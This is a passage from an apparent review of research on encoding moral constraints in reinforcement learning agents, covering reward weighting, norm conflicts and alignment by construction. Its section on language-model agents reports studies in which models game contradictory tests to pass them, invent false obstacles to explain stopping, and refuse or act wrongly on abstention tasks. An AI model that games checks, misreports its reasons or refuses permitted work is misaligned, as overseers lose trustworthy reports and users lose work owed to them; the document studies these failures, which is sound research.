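If $\theta_T$ is above zero, this probability approaches 1 as $u_T$ grows, even where people never reward the task action. For example, if a request is urgent enough, an assistant will almost surely share a document it should never share. Setting $\theta_T$ to zero prevents this, but the agent then never chooses the task action more than half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

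Brennan and colleagues also computed the best fixed weights for a simulated environment with 144 situations, including 60 where humans never reward the task. The weights were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. With conduct stakes of 2.5, the agent would break the rule more often than not once the task stakes exceeded $2.98 \times 2.5 / 2.18 \approx 3.4$.

Their model has single choices instead of an MDP, and part of the result comes from the formula, which gives both actions some probability at any finite weights. But an agent that always took the action with the higher weighted score would still switch to the task action at the same price. This is consistent with Theorem 2, because a finite MDP has a largest possible task reward and the algorithm accounts for that reward when it sets the weight. The guarantee covers only the MDP for which the designer computed the weight, so a customer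 can get the agent to violate the constraint by offering more than that MDP allowed for.

Brennan and colleagues favour an agent that learns, separately for each situation, how often people reward each action. Raising the stakes of the task does not affect this agent, although later training that rewards only the task can undo what it has learned.

### When no finite weight is enough

The proof of Theorem 2 needs the number of deterministic policies to be finite. A robot that can choose any speed has infinitely many.

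Let $x$ be the robot's speed on a scale from 0 (slowest) to 1 (fastest). Suppose the trip is worth $5 + 3x$ and the expected number of injuries is $0.1x^2$. The only ethical choice under a ban on all risk is $x = 0$. With a weight of $w$, the robot maximises

$$5 + 3x - 0.1\,w x^2.$$

The slope of this expression is $3 - 0.2wx$, so for weights of at least 15 the best speed is $x = 15/w$. A weight of 1,000 gives a speed of 0.015, and a weight of a million gives 0.000015. No finite weight makes the best speed zero, so the robot learns to break the norm even though an ethical policy exists. The violation is small when the weight is large.

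This happens because the first small increase in speed brings a definite gain and almost no extra harm. If the expected number of injuries were $0.1x$ instead, harm would rise at a constant rate with speed, and any weight above 30 would keep the robot at $x = 0$.

Restricting the robot to a finite list of speeds makes the theorem hold again, but the required weight then depends on how closely spaced the speeds are. If the slowest speed above zero is 0.01, choosing it gains 0.03 points and adds 0.00001 expected injuries, so the weight must exceed 3,000. If the speeds are spaced ten times more closely, so that the slowest is 0.001, the weight must exceed 30,000.

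### Why a weight cannot always replace a tolerance

If the town tolerates 0.001 expected injuries per trip, the robot with adjustable speed needs a weight of 150. It then travels at a speed of 0.1 and causes exactly the permitted expected harm. In this example, every tolerance up to 0.1 corresponds to some weight because the trade-off between speed and safety is a smooth curve.

The robot that chooses between Short and Long has a straight-line trade-off, and at a tolerance of 0.05 it needs an even lottery between them. Short is the only best policy at any weight below 30, and Long is the only best policy at any weight above 30. At 30, the shadow price, both routes and every lottery between them score equally, so no weight makes the even lottery the only best policy. A training method that adjusts the weight until the average risk meets the tolerance would move the weight towards 30, where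 the robot would tend to switch back and forth between the two routes.

Linear weights can reach the corners of the set of attainable values, but they cannot single out a point along one of its flat sides. Ethical embedding avoids this difficulty because it defines an ethical policy as one with the highest possible moral value. As Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper, such a policy lies at an extreme of the set, where a linear weight can find it. A constraint with a tolerance usually requires a point between these extremes, which a linear weight cannot single out if it lies on a flat side.

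When a weighted sum of two given rewards fails, a different reward may fail too, because rewards based on the current state and action cannot express every task. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks that no such reward can express for each of three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions that an agent goes through). They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does.

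A small example shows how a reward can fail. A robot passes two crossings on every trip and may keep left or right at each, but it must make the same choice at both so that pedestrians can predict it. The acceptable policies are left-left and right-right. Let $l_1$ and $r_1$ be the rewards for left and right at the first crossing, and $l_2$ and $r_2$ those at the second. Both acceptable policies must score higher than both unacceptable ones, so their combined score must be higher too. But

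$$(l_1 + l_2) + (r_1 + r_2) = (l_1 + r_2) + (r_1 + l_2),$$

so the two pairs always have the same combined score, and no choice of rewards works. The designer can solve the problem by including the robot's first choice in the state, after which a penalty for switching sides is enough.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2023) show that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. They find similar limits for most tasks that depend on the spread of outcomes, and for tasks about what the agent could do, such as always remaining able to return to its starting point.

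A strict priority, in which the task only breaks moral ties, generally cannot be written as a weighted sum. In the delivery robot example, strict priority ranks Stay above any lottery that includes Short, because Stay carries no risk. But at any fixed weight, a lottery that almost always picks Long and otherwise picks Short scores close to 5, so the weighted sum ranks it above Stay, which scores 0. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which only requires the reward to rank the right policy first, regardless of how it orders the rest.

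How the reward ranks the other policies matters when the best one becomes unavailable. At a weight of 40, the robot correctly takes Long. If roadworks close that route, Short scores $8 - 4 = 4$ and Stay scores 0, so a robot retrained with the same weight would drive through the crowd.

### Why use a reward at all?

By the time the algorithm has found the weight, it has already computed the values of the ethical-optimal policy. A designer who controls the agent could simply install that policy. It is also possible to find it with two linear programs, one that finds the highest moral value and another that maximises task value without giving up any of it. (Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that constrained MDPs cannot express an ordering between objectives, but solving two of these programs in sequence does express it.)

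Turning a moral constraint into a reward is useful because the designer may not control the agent. Rodríguez Soto calls his method an environment-designer approach because it sets the rewards so that behaving ethically is in the agent's best interest. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) add that designers cannot count on other people to choose a learning algorithm that puts morality first, but an ordinary algorithm is enough once the environment has a single, suitable reward.

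This makes sense for something like a shared training platform, where outside developers bring their own algorithms and the platform sets the rewards. It is less convincing when developers run the training themselves, because anyone who can choose the learning algorithm can usually edit the reward too, and a developer who wants faster deliveries has a reason to lower the ethical weight.

### Several learning agents

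When several agents learn in the same environment, the best policy for one can depend on what the others do. Researchers model this as a Markov game, an MDP in which several agents act at the same time and each has its own rewards. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. A dominant policy meets a much stronger condition, because it is best for an agent whatever the others do.

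The 2023 version of ethical embedding requires each agent to have a policy that, whatever the other agents do, minimizes its norm violations, maximizes its praise, and is the best of its ethical policies for the agent's own task. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that some finite weight then makes these policies dominant under the combined reward. The proof again depends on there being finitely many deterministic policies.

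Many ordinary norms fail this condition. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow alley and a norm forbids each to block the other. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Either arrangement is ethical, but the correct choice for each robot depends on which side the other takes, so neither has a dominant policy and the theorem does not apply.

To compute the weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues hold all agents but one to their ethical policies and run the single-agent algorithm for the remaining one. They repeat this for each agent and use the largest weight they find. This also assumes that a weight large enough to keep an agent ethical when the others are ethical is large enough however the others behave. They have in mind cases where a few agents can do all the good that is needed, such as when a child falls into a shallow pond and one rescuer is enough.

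The assumption fails when an agent loses more by behaving well if the other agents behave badly. A robot that waits its turn at a loading bay may lose a minute if the others wait too, but an hour if they all push in. A weight computed on the assumption that the others wait is only large enough to offset the lost minute. If the dominance condition holds, a larger weight would offset the lost hour, but this procedure will not find it.

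Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a game in which two agents gather apples on a grid of twelve squares. Each needs a certain number of apples to survive, and one is better at gathering than the other. They can put apples into a donation box or take them out. With the computed weight, the agents learned to use the box so that both survived.

### An approximate method for larger games

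Exact embedding becomes impractical in larger games. It requires every agent to see the whole environment, and it needs a learning algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that no algorithm based on deep neural networks is known to have that guarantee, and that without such networks the computation would take too long.

In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore replace the exact calculation with a search. They first train the agents with an algorithm that puts the moral reward before the task reward, and use the result as a reference. They then choose a weight for the moral reward, train the agents on the combined reward, and check whether the group's total moral return is close enough to the reference. If it is, they try a smaller weight, and if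 not, a larger one. Each trial halves the range in which the smallest sufficient weight could lie.

Their version of the apple game has five agents and more than $10^{64}$ states. An agent needs 40 apples to survive a season of 500 steps. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick an apple and inefficient ones in 15%. An agent earns 0.7 points of moral reward for donating an apple when it has enough to survive, and loses 1 point for taking an apple from the box when it doesn't need one.

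| | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weight found by the search | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| Seasons in which all five survive, with this weight | 100% | 98% |
| Seasons in which all five survive, with a weight of zero | 10% | 66% |

In the final test, the agents learned independently, with a different algorithm from the one used in the search. The results support the idea that the reward itself encourages the behaviour. They also confirmed that weights of 5 or more are excessive, since the agents then did worse on their own objective and hardly better on the moral one.

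The search took six training runs per game, averaging about 70 million steps each. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also assume that a sufficient weight exists and that every larger weight is sufficient, both of which the exact method proves. But a larger weight could lead to worse behaviour in a game with several equilibria and learners that may not find any of them. The search could then discard the wrong half of the range.

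The check on moral returns is also loose. It accepts a difference of up to 4 points in the group's total, and the reference totals were about 40 and 29. Because praise and penalties go into the same sum, ten unjustified withdrawals from the box would subtract 10 points, and fifteen extra donations would add 10.5. Agents could therefore break the norm repeatedly and still pass, much as the parcel robot could make up for crossing the playground. In the game with four efficient agents, the typical agent took apples from the box only when it needed them, but the check did not require this.

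Adding up the returns of all five agents can also hide what happens to the weakest one. The same game is meant to teach the other agents to help the single inefficient one. The group's total moral return was slightly higher than in the reference, but the inefficient agent's task return was −18.1, compared with −7.9 in the reference. Agents lose a point for every step they spend below the survival threshold, so the inefficient agent had apparently spent more time short of apples.

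## What to do when no policy satisfies everything

If no policy satisfies every demand, at least one demand has to be relaxed or dropped. A designer who leaves that choice to the training reward may get an arbitrary result, as with the parcel robot that learned to cross the playground. Other methods make the choice more deliberately, but each relies on a moral judgement that is easy to overlook.

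Suppose the robot carrying urgent medicine has three policies:

| Policy | Chance of injuring someone | Chance of failing to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| P1: drive all the way | 0.02 | 0 |
| P2: stay in the depot | 0 | 1 |
| P3: drive, but turn back if the street is crowded | 0.005 | 0.4 |

The norms are "never risk injury" and "always deliver". No policy meets both, and none beats another on both.

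| Response | Result | Judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank injury first | P2 | No delivery is worth any extra risk of injury |
| Rank delivery first | P1 | No gain in safety is worth any extra risk of a missed delivery |
| Add up violations, with a weight of 100 on injury | P3 | One injury is as bad as 100 missed deliveries |
| Minimise the worst violation, with the same weight | P3 | Only the larger violation matters |
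| Drop one norm | P1 or P2 | A norm that has to give way has no further claim |
| Add a second-best duty | Any of the three, plus a duty afterwards | Some ways of failing are worse than others |
| Lower the delivery target to 60% | P3, if the town tolerates a risk of 0.005 | Patients should bear the shortfall |
| Stop and refer the case to a person | P2, plus a call for help | Waiting is acceptable |

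### Ranking the norms

A strict ranking compares policies on the most important norm first and uses the next norm only to break ties. If avoiding injury ranks first, P2 would be chosen even if P1's risk of injury were one in a billion. Exact ties between risks are rare, so lower-ranked norms hardly ever affect the choice.

*MoralityGym* uses a slightly softer ranking. Its designers arrange norms in a "morality chain", from the most to the least important, and score a policy between 0 and 1 on each. The overall score is a weighted average. The last of $k$ norms has weight $w_k = 1$, and the others follow from

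$$w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a score that should count. With $\beta = 0.01$, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and a third norm above them would have a weight of 20,200. An improvement of 0.01 on one norm then outweighs anything the policy does on all the norms below it.

Delivery can still outweigh a small difference in injury risk. A policy that always delivered with an injury risk of 0.002 would lose $200 \times 0.002 = 0.4$ weighted points, while P2 loses 1 for never delivering, so P2 would score lower. Whoever sets $\beta$ therefore decides how much risk of injury is negligible.

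The benchmark contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can divert it, which kills three, or push a bystander in front of it, which kills only the bystander. The order of two norms determines the best action:

| Action | Score with "no personal harm" first | Score with "minimise harm" first |
|---|---|---|
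| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When avoiding personal harm is ranked first, letting five people die instead of three lowers the score by only 0.002. A score close to 1 is therefore very weak evidence of how well a policy meets the lower-ranked norms.

The researchers tested five agents, four of them based on common learning algorithms. All four received 100 points for reaching a goal and lost one per step. One learned from this task reward alone. Another also lost points for moral costs, and two treated moral cost as a constraint with a limit. The fifth acted at random. The results below cover 14 combinations of scenario and morality chain:

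| Agent | Lowest score | Highest score | Better than random in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward minus moral cost | 0.786 | 0.996 | 14 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.470 | 0.906 | 12 |
| Task reward only | 0.019 | 0.520 | 2 |
| Constraint with an adjustable penalty | 0.019 | 0.764 | 1 |
| Random | 0.051 | 0.955 | |

In the scenario the paper highlights, the agent with moral costs in its reward scored 0.996 and the agent with only a task reward scored 0.192. But the random agent scored 0.955, probably because the most important norm was against pushing people, which a random agent seldom does. The poor results of the agent with an adjustable penalty are more informative. One possible explanation is that in a dilemma where somebody dies whatever happens, there may be no policy that meets the limit on moral cost, so a method designed to find compliant policies cannot find one.

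The researchers acknowledge that a strict order cannot represent a tragic dilemma between equally important norms. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* instead uses a partial order over the agent's moral reasons, which can leave two of them unranked. The order settles conflicts between obligations, so the rewards that train the agent to fulfil each obligation need not include trade-offs.

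*Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains* (Rosen, 2026) describes a doctoral project, still in progress, to extend morality chains to teams, with the task as the lowest priority. Rosen aims to calculate weights large enough to enforce a strict ranking among deterministic policies.

### Weighing violations and minimising the worst one

With a weight of 100 on injury, the weighted sums for P1, P2 and P3 are 2, 1 and 0.9, so P3 has the lowest total. P3 remains best for any weight between about 27 and 120, while P1 is best below that range and P2 is best above it. People who disagree about the exact weight may therefore still agree on the policy.

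Minimising the worst violation also requires weights, because violations must be on a common scale to be compared. On the raw probabilities, the worst violations are 0.02 for P1, 1 for P2 and 0.4 for P3. The rule selects P1, but only because injuries are rarer than missed deliveries. If injuries count 100 times as much, the figures become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the rule selects P3.

At a weight of 150, the two methods select different policies. The sums for P1, P2 and P3 are 3, 1 and 1.15, which favours P2, while the worst violations are 3, 1 and 0.75, which favours P3. The worst-case rule suits a designer who wants to keep the loss from falling mostly on one norm, but it can permit avoidable violations of other norms. Suppose a fourth policy had P3's injury risk of 0.005 and never failed to deliver. At a weight of 100, both policies would have a worst violation of 0.5, so the rule would rank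 them equally, even though P3 leaves 40% of patients without their medicine. A designer can fix this by comparing the second-worst violations when the worst ones tie.

### Suspending or dropping norms

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) presents an early method for handling norm conflicts in MDPs. Earlier planners could find the policy most likely to satisfy a list of norms. But when the norms conflict, every policy has zero probability of satisfying them all, so these planners score a good policy the same as a terrible one.

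Their solution is to let the agent suspend any norm for one step at a time, at a cost equal to the norm's weight. The agent then looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost, discounted by 0.99 per step. They tested it on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Do not injure humans or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
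| Do not interrupt people who are talking | 5 |
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |

In one test, vacuuming up a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle would dry in three steps. The penalty for waiting was $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 = 2.97$, far less than the 200 for damage, so the robot waited. In another, broken glass was on the floor and a person had a 0.125 chance of walking into the room at each step. The penalty for ignoring the glass for one step was at least $1 + 40{,}000 \times 0.125 = 5{,}001$, so the robot vacuumed it up despite the damage.

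In the last test, the robot could warn the person, who was probably on the phone. Interrupting the call had an expected penalty of about 4, and leaving the glass on the floor forever added $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The total of about 104 was less than 200, so the robot gave the warning and never cleaned up.

That decision depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. With a discount factor of 0.999, leaving the floor dirty forever would carry a total penalty of 1,000, and the robot would do better to clean up the glass and accept the damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it is debatable whether later violations should count for less. The time their method takes also grows exponentially with the number of norms.

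A designer can instead drop some of the norms entirely. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) gives the example of an employee who must not disclose confidential information to other companies but must share information about a joint project with one of them. The method looks for a conflict-free set of norms that includes the most important and relevant ones.

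For the medicine robot, dropping "never risk injury" leads to P1, and dropping "always deliver" leads to P2. P3 breaks both norms, so it is never chosen, although many people would consider it a sensible compromise.

Dropping a norm also means that it no longer limits how badly the agent breaks it. Suppose the robot could also race through the crowd, delivering the medicine a minute sooner with a 0.3 chance of injuring someone. Without the injury norm, this policy and P1 both comply, and a robot that earns points for speed will choose to race. Suspending the norm with a penalty avoids this because the robot still has a reason to keep the risk low.

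### Duties that apply once a norm is broken

Choosing which norm to break does not settle what the agent should do after breaking it. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to place an order. Philosophers call the second obligation a contrary-to-duty obligation because it takes effect only when the agent has violated another duty.

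Such obligations cause trouble in logic, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. His puzzle can be adapted to the robot:

1. The robot ought to deliver the medicine.
2. It ought to be that, if the robot delivers the medicine, it tells the ward to expect it.
3. If the robot does not deliver the medicine, it ought not to tell the ward to expect it.
4. The robot does not deliver the medicine.

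Statements 1 and 2 seem to imply that the robot ought to tell the ward to expect the medicine, while statements 3 and 4 imply that it ought not to. Yet all four are reasonable together.

In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, where everyone does everything they should. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains why this is not enough. Once the robot has failed to deliver, nothing it does next can make the world ideal, so the logic has to rank worlds on more than two levels. Delivering is best, failing and being honest about it is worse, and failing and misleading the ward is worse still.

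An MDP can express these levels with penalties, as long as the state records whether the robot has failed. If the robot loses 1 point for failing to deliver and another 0.5 for misleading the ward afterwards, the three outcomes score 0, −1 and −1.5. The designer should be careful with bonuses for making amends, because if the robot instead earned 2 points for apologising after a failure, failing and apologising would score 1 while delivering would score 0, and the robot would learn to fail on purpose.

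Giving the same penalty for every imperfect outcome does not work either, because a robot that has already failed then gains nothing by being honest. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* identifies contrary-to-duty obligations as a difficulty for its own supervisor. It suggests grading penalties by how much of the norm system the agent violates, but leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle such cases from graded penalties.

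Testing these duties takes some care, because an agent that usually complies will rarely reach the states where they apply. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* therefore forces the agent to make a move that violates its main duty, then checks whether the secondary duty holds from the resulting state. This test would also reveal that the linear program described earlier leaves behaviour undefined in states that the planned policy never visits.

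### Choosing under several moral theories

Sometimes people disagree about which moral theory to use to judge the policies. Kolker and colleagues address this with a procedure based on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, in which people imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes.

An outcome counts against a policy if, according to some moral theory, another policy could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects when the agent chose. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it has reason for regret because it gave up that chance. If it researches the drug and fails, it has no reason for regret because research still had the better prospects.

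A policy's "non-acceptability" is its probability of leading to an outcome of this kind, summed over all the theories. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest total. If one theory ranks above another, the lower-ranked theory cannot count against a policy that is better according to the higher-ranked one.

If the medicine robot's planner gives equal rank to a theory based only on injuries and a theory based only on deliveries, P1 has a non-acceptability of 0.02, P2 of 1 and P3 of $0.005 + 0.4 = 0.405$, so the planner chooses P1. The paper's formula also depends on how many alternative outcomes count against each policy, but this does not change the choice here. In this case, ranking the theories equally makes an injury count the same as a missed delivery, so the ranking is not neutral.

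Kolker and colleagues tested the procedure on a dilemma about a diabetic called Hal, who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simulation, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin, and Carla has a 0.1 chance without hers. When one theory considers only Hal's welfare and another considers only Carla's, Hal should steal the insulin if the two theories rank equally. If Carla's welfare ranks first, he should wait at home, because any risk to her is unacceptable.

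When the theories rank equally, stealing has a non-acceptability of 0.109, which Kolker and colleagues interpret as a sign of a moral dilemma. If Hal's welfare ranks first, the planner finds a policy with the same expected harm to both people, but the non-acceptability falls to zero because the ranking stops the danger to Carla from counting against Hal. Someone can therefore have a reasonable complaint even when the score is low.

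The procedure compares every possible history of every remaining policy, so Kolker and colleagues recommend it only for small problems. They contrast it with an approach by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, who give each moral theory a limited voting budget and weight the theory by how much credence it deserves. No theory then has absolute priority over another, but somebody has to decide on the credences.

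### Changing the target or the options

If delivery is a target for the task rather than a duty, the designer can lower it. With an injury tolerance of 0.005, the robot can deliver 60% of the time by following P3. With a tolerance of 0.01, it can choose P1 one time in three and P3 otherwise, which raises deliveries to 73%. Lowering the target is reasonable if the robot delivers shoes, but a designer who treats delivery of urgent medicine as a target assumes that patients have no moral claim to it.

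Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, give an example in which the agent resolves a conflict by finding a new option. An uncrewed ship must stop a pirate attack but should also inspect an unknown object adrift in a shipping lane. It cannot do both in time, but a small aerial drone can mark the object with a beacon so that the ship can deal with the pirates first and inspect the object later. A planner will find this solution only if its model includes this use of the drone, so it is worth checking the model for missing actions before relaxing any norm.

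In another of their simulations, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the uncrewed ship can reach only one in time. Ranking the norms doesn't help because the four conflicting duties all come from the same norm. Jones and colleagues compared going to the nearest ship, going to the one with the highest potential ransom, and maximising the expected ransom saved. As expected, the last strategy saved the most ransom. But ransom may not be the right measure, and counting the crew members on each ship could lead to a different choice.

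Jones and colleagues also simulated a ship that had lost a sailor overboard while under urgent orders to return to port. Weighing the rescue against the orders gave a good balance between the two, but sometimes made the ship leave for port after it had spotted the sailor. They consider this unacceptable because people regard rescue as a duty once they have seen the person in danger. A policy that let the ship abandon the search only while the sailor was still missing achieved nearly the same balance of rescues and returns, without abandoning anyone the ship had spotted.

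### What language-model agents do with impossible tasks

A designer can also tell the agent to stop and ask a person. Researchers have tested whether agents based on large language models do this when they cannot complete a task within the rules.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. Some versions changed a single expected result, so that a correct program might return 4 where the test expected 5. Others added a second test that contradicted the first. The instructions told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so passing the tests always meant breaking the rules. An agent could still comply by writing a correct program and failing the test, or by reporting the problem. The constraint was therefore feasible but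 not jointly satisfiable with the target of passing every test.

GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of realistic, multi-file tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of simpler, single-file tasks with one altered result.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the simpler tasks. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% under the loosest prompt, which asked it to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The rate stayed above 85% when the researchers removed the demand to pass all the tests, so the conflict within that prompt does not explain the result. Telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any faulty test reduced its rate to 1%, but o3, an earlier OpenAI model, still had a rate of 33% under the same instruction. Stricter wording had much less effect on the realistic tasks, where it reduced GPT-5's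 rate from 66% to 54%.

Giving the agents a definite way to stop worked better there. When they could end the task immediately by submitting a flag for human intervention, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The flag had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues recommend such an option because it only slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

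All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) applied a similar test to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Each programming task contained a real fault and a test that no correct repair could pass. Zhang varied what the models learned about other agents' behaviour and punishments, and sometimes gave them a forged authorisation. The three models handled the conflict differently, so a safeguard that works for one may not work for another.

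Other experiments suggest that deciding when to stop remains difficult for agents. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version in which the agent should act and one in which it should not. An agent had to get both versions right, so always refusing would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. The models were 21 percentage points more accurate when they should act than when they should refrain.

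Agents can also recognise the problem too late. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often continued with tasks even though they lacked an essential capability. Depending on the model, continuing until the task failed cost 2.3 to 5 times as much as stopping early.

Stopping is of limited use if the agent misreports why it stopped, because people will then probably try to fix the wrong problem. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) studied agents whose rules together blocked every honest way out of a conversation. The agents invented obstacles, such as an audit restriction or a system timeout, and presented them as facts. The setup was deliberately harsh, so it does not show how often agents invent excuses in ordinary use. But a company could easily create the same situation by requiring an agent to be helpful and truthful while forbidding it to mention the rule that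 prevents it from helping.

### When refusing breaks a duty

Refusing to finish a programming exercise harms nobody, but in many of the other examples, doing nothing is one of the harmful options. Five people die if the agent does nothing about the trolley, and the vacuum robot allows someone to be injured if it ignores the broken glass. In a simpler version of the insulin case, Hal has an 84% chance of dying if he waits two hours, while he and Carla each have a 25% chance of dying if he takes the insulin.

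A designer should therefore treat refusal as another policy, with its own violations. For the medicine robot, refusing is P2, which leaves every patient without medicine. If a human courier can deliver in time on 70% of occasions and poses no risk to anyone, calling one gives an injury risk of 0 and a 0.3 chance of failing to deliver in time. Calling the courier is then no worse than P2 or P3 on any norm, and better than each on at least one.

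But the courier's trip could also injure someone. If the chance of that is 0.01, the weighted total is $100 \times 0.01 + 0.3 = 1.3$, worse than P3's 0.9. The robot's own safety record would still look perfect because the injuries would happen on the courier's trips, so an operator who judges the robot only by its own violations will refer too many cases.

Referral can prevent a violation only if the agent asks for help while a person can still meet the constraint from the state they take over. A robot that calls from the depot leaves the courier enough time, but one that waits until it is stuck in the crowd may not.

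## Does feasibility support alignment by construction?

An agent is aligned by construction if its design guarantees that it will behave as it should, so that nobody has to establish this by testing it afterwards. A proof that a compliant policy exists can look like most of such a guarantee. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The formal constraint captures what morality requires of the agent.
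2. The model matches the world in which the agent acts.
3. Some policy in the model complies with the constraint.
4. The agent's design or training gives it such a policy.
5. The agent goes on complying once it is in use.

If all five premises are true, the agent is aligned by construction. Feasibility results establish only premise 3. Embedding theorems, which turn a constraint into a reward, also establish part of premise 4. If the first three premises hold, an agent that optimises the reward exactly will comply with the constraint.

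Suppose a designer is 90% confident in each premise. In the worst case, where no two premises can fail together, the designer should be only 50% confident in the conclusion. Proving premise 3 raises that to 60%.

### What counts as moral

In theorems about ethical policies, a policy is ethical if it scores highest on the moral reward, and the proofs hold no matter what that reward contains. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an extreme case, an early example by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman called Cake or Death. An agent does not know whether the ethical act is to bake three people a cake or to kill them, and it can act at once or ask a companion first. Baking earns 1 point of "true" ethical utility in one possible state, and killing earns 3 in the other.

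If the two states are equally likely and the wrong action earns nothing, baking at once has an expected reward of 0.5, killing at once 1.5, and asking first 2. The agent therefore learns to ask first, and in the second state it then kills three people, which is the morally best action according to its reward function. The example may be a joke, but ethical embedding would work just as well with this reward function as with a decent one.

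Less absurd rewards can also misrepresent morality. With a single moral reward, an action can be good or bad in only one respect, but promises and harms seem to give us reasons of different kinds that we cannot always add up. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore prefer a later framework by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which has a separate reward for each value and ranks the values by importance, though they object that the ranking is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner appointment, but in other situations a promise might outweigh a small benefit to the child. The framework also counts the agent's own achievement as a moral value and lets it outrank some of the others, so designers may end up training the agent to put its task before morality.

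Knoks and Slavkovik claim only that, other things being equal, an approach is more promising the better it fits the concepts philosophers use for morality, and they do not treat their analysis as decisive.

A defender of alignment by construction can make premise 1 easier to satisfy by weakening it. Researchers who study norms in groups of artificial agents often start with stipulated norms, so it is clear that moral behaviour is whatever complies with them. Similarly, a town could pass an ordinance that delivery robots may injure at most one person per million trips, and a constraint could capture that ordinance exactly. But the conclusion also becomes weaker, because the design now guarantees only that the robot follows the ordinance, which may be a bad one.

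In their ethics statement, Svegliato and colleagues stress that defining an ethically compliant system does not guarantee perfect compliance in the real world, because the system is only as good as its model of the task, its ethical framework and the information supplied to that framework. They want developers to document these limits. A car's manual might state that its constraint covers pedestrians but not wildlife.

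They also suggest that when stakeholders disagree, a developer could require the policy to satisfy several ethical frameworks at once. This makes premise 1 more plausible but premise 3 less so, because adding a framework can only remove policies from the permitted set.

### How wrong the model can be

No model matches the world exactly, so premise 2 has to be a matter of degree. Suppose that at every step, the model and the world agree about what happens next except with probability $\varepsilon$. Over $N$ steps, the chance that they ever come apart is at most $N\varepsilon$. For any fixed policy,

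$$P_{\text{world}}(\text{violation}) \le P_{\text{model}}(\text{violation}) + N\varepsilon.$$

With 30 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a policy that carries no risk in the model has a risk of at most 0.03 in the world. This bound meets a tolerance of 0.05, but not a ban on all risk. A proof can therefore still hold despite small errors in the model if the modeled risk is far enough below the tolerance, which is impossible when the tolerance is zero.

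Estimating $\varepsilon$ is the difficult part, because it has to include events that nobody thought of when building the model, such as a deer on the road. A shield needs no probabilities, but its designers still have to list everything that could happen.

Adding possibilities to the model makes premise 2 more likely to hold but premise 3 harder to satisfy. If the model allows a pedestrian to leap in front of the robot at any moment, it covers almost anything pedestrians might do, but the robot may then be unable to move at all without some chance of an injury.

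### A policy can exist without being selected

A feasibility proof is correct even if only one of a robot's billion billion deterministic policies satisfies the moral constraint. In that case, a robot that picked its policy at random would almost certainly violate the constraint.

Training is much better than choosing at random, but it cannot always distinguish compliant policies from the rest. Suppose two policies differ only in fog, where one stops and the other drives on at full speed, and the robot never meets fog in training. Both policies earn the same reward in training, so changing the size of the rewards cannot make the robot learn the first rather than the second. Embedding theorems do not help, because both policies are optimal in the training model. The designer has to add fog to the model, which is a repair to premise 2.

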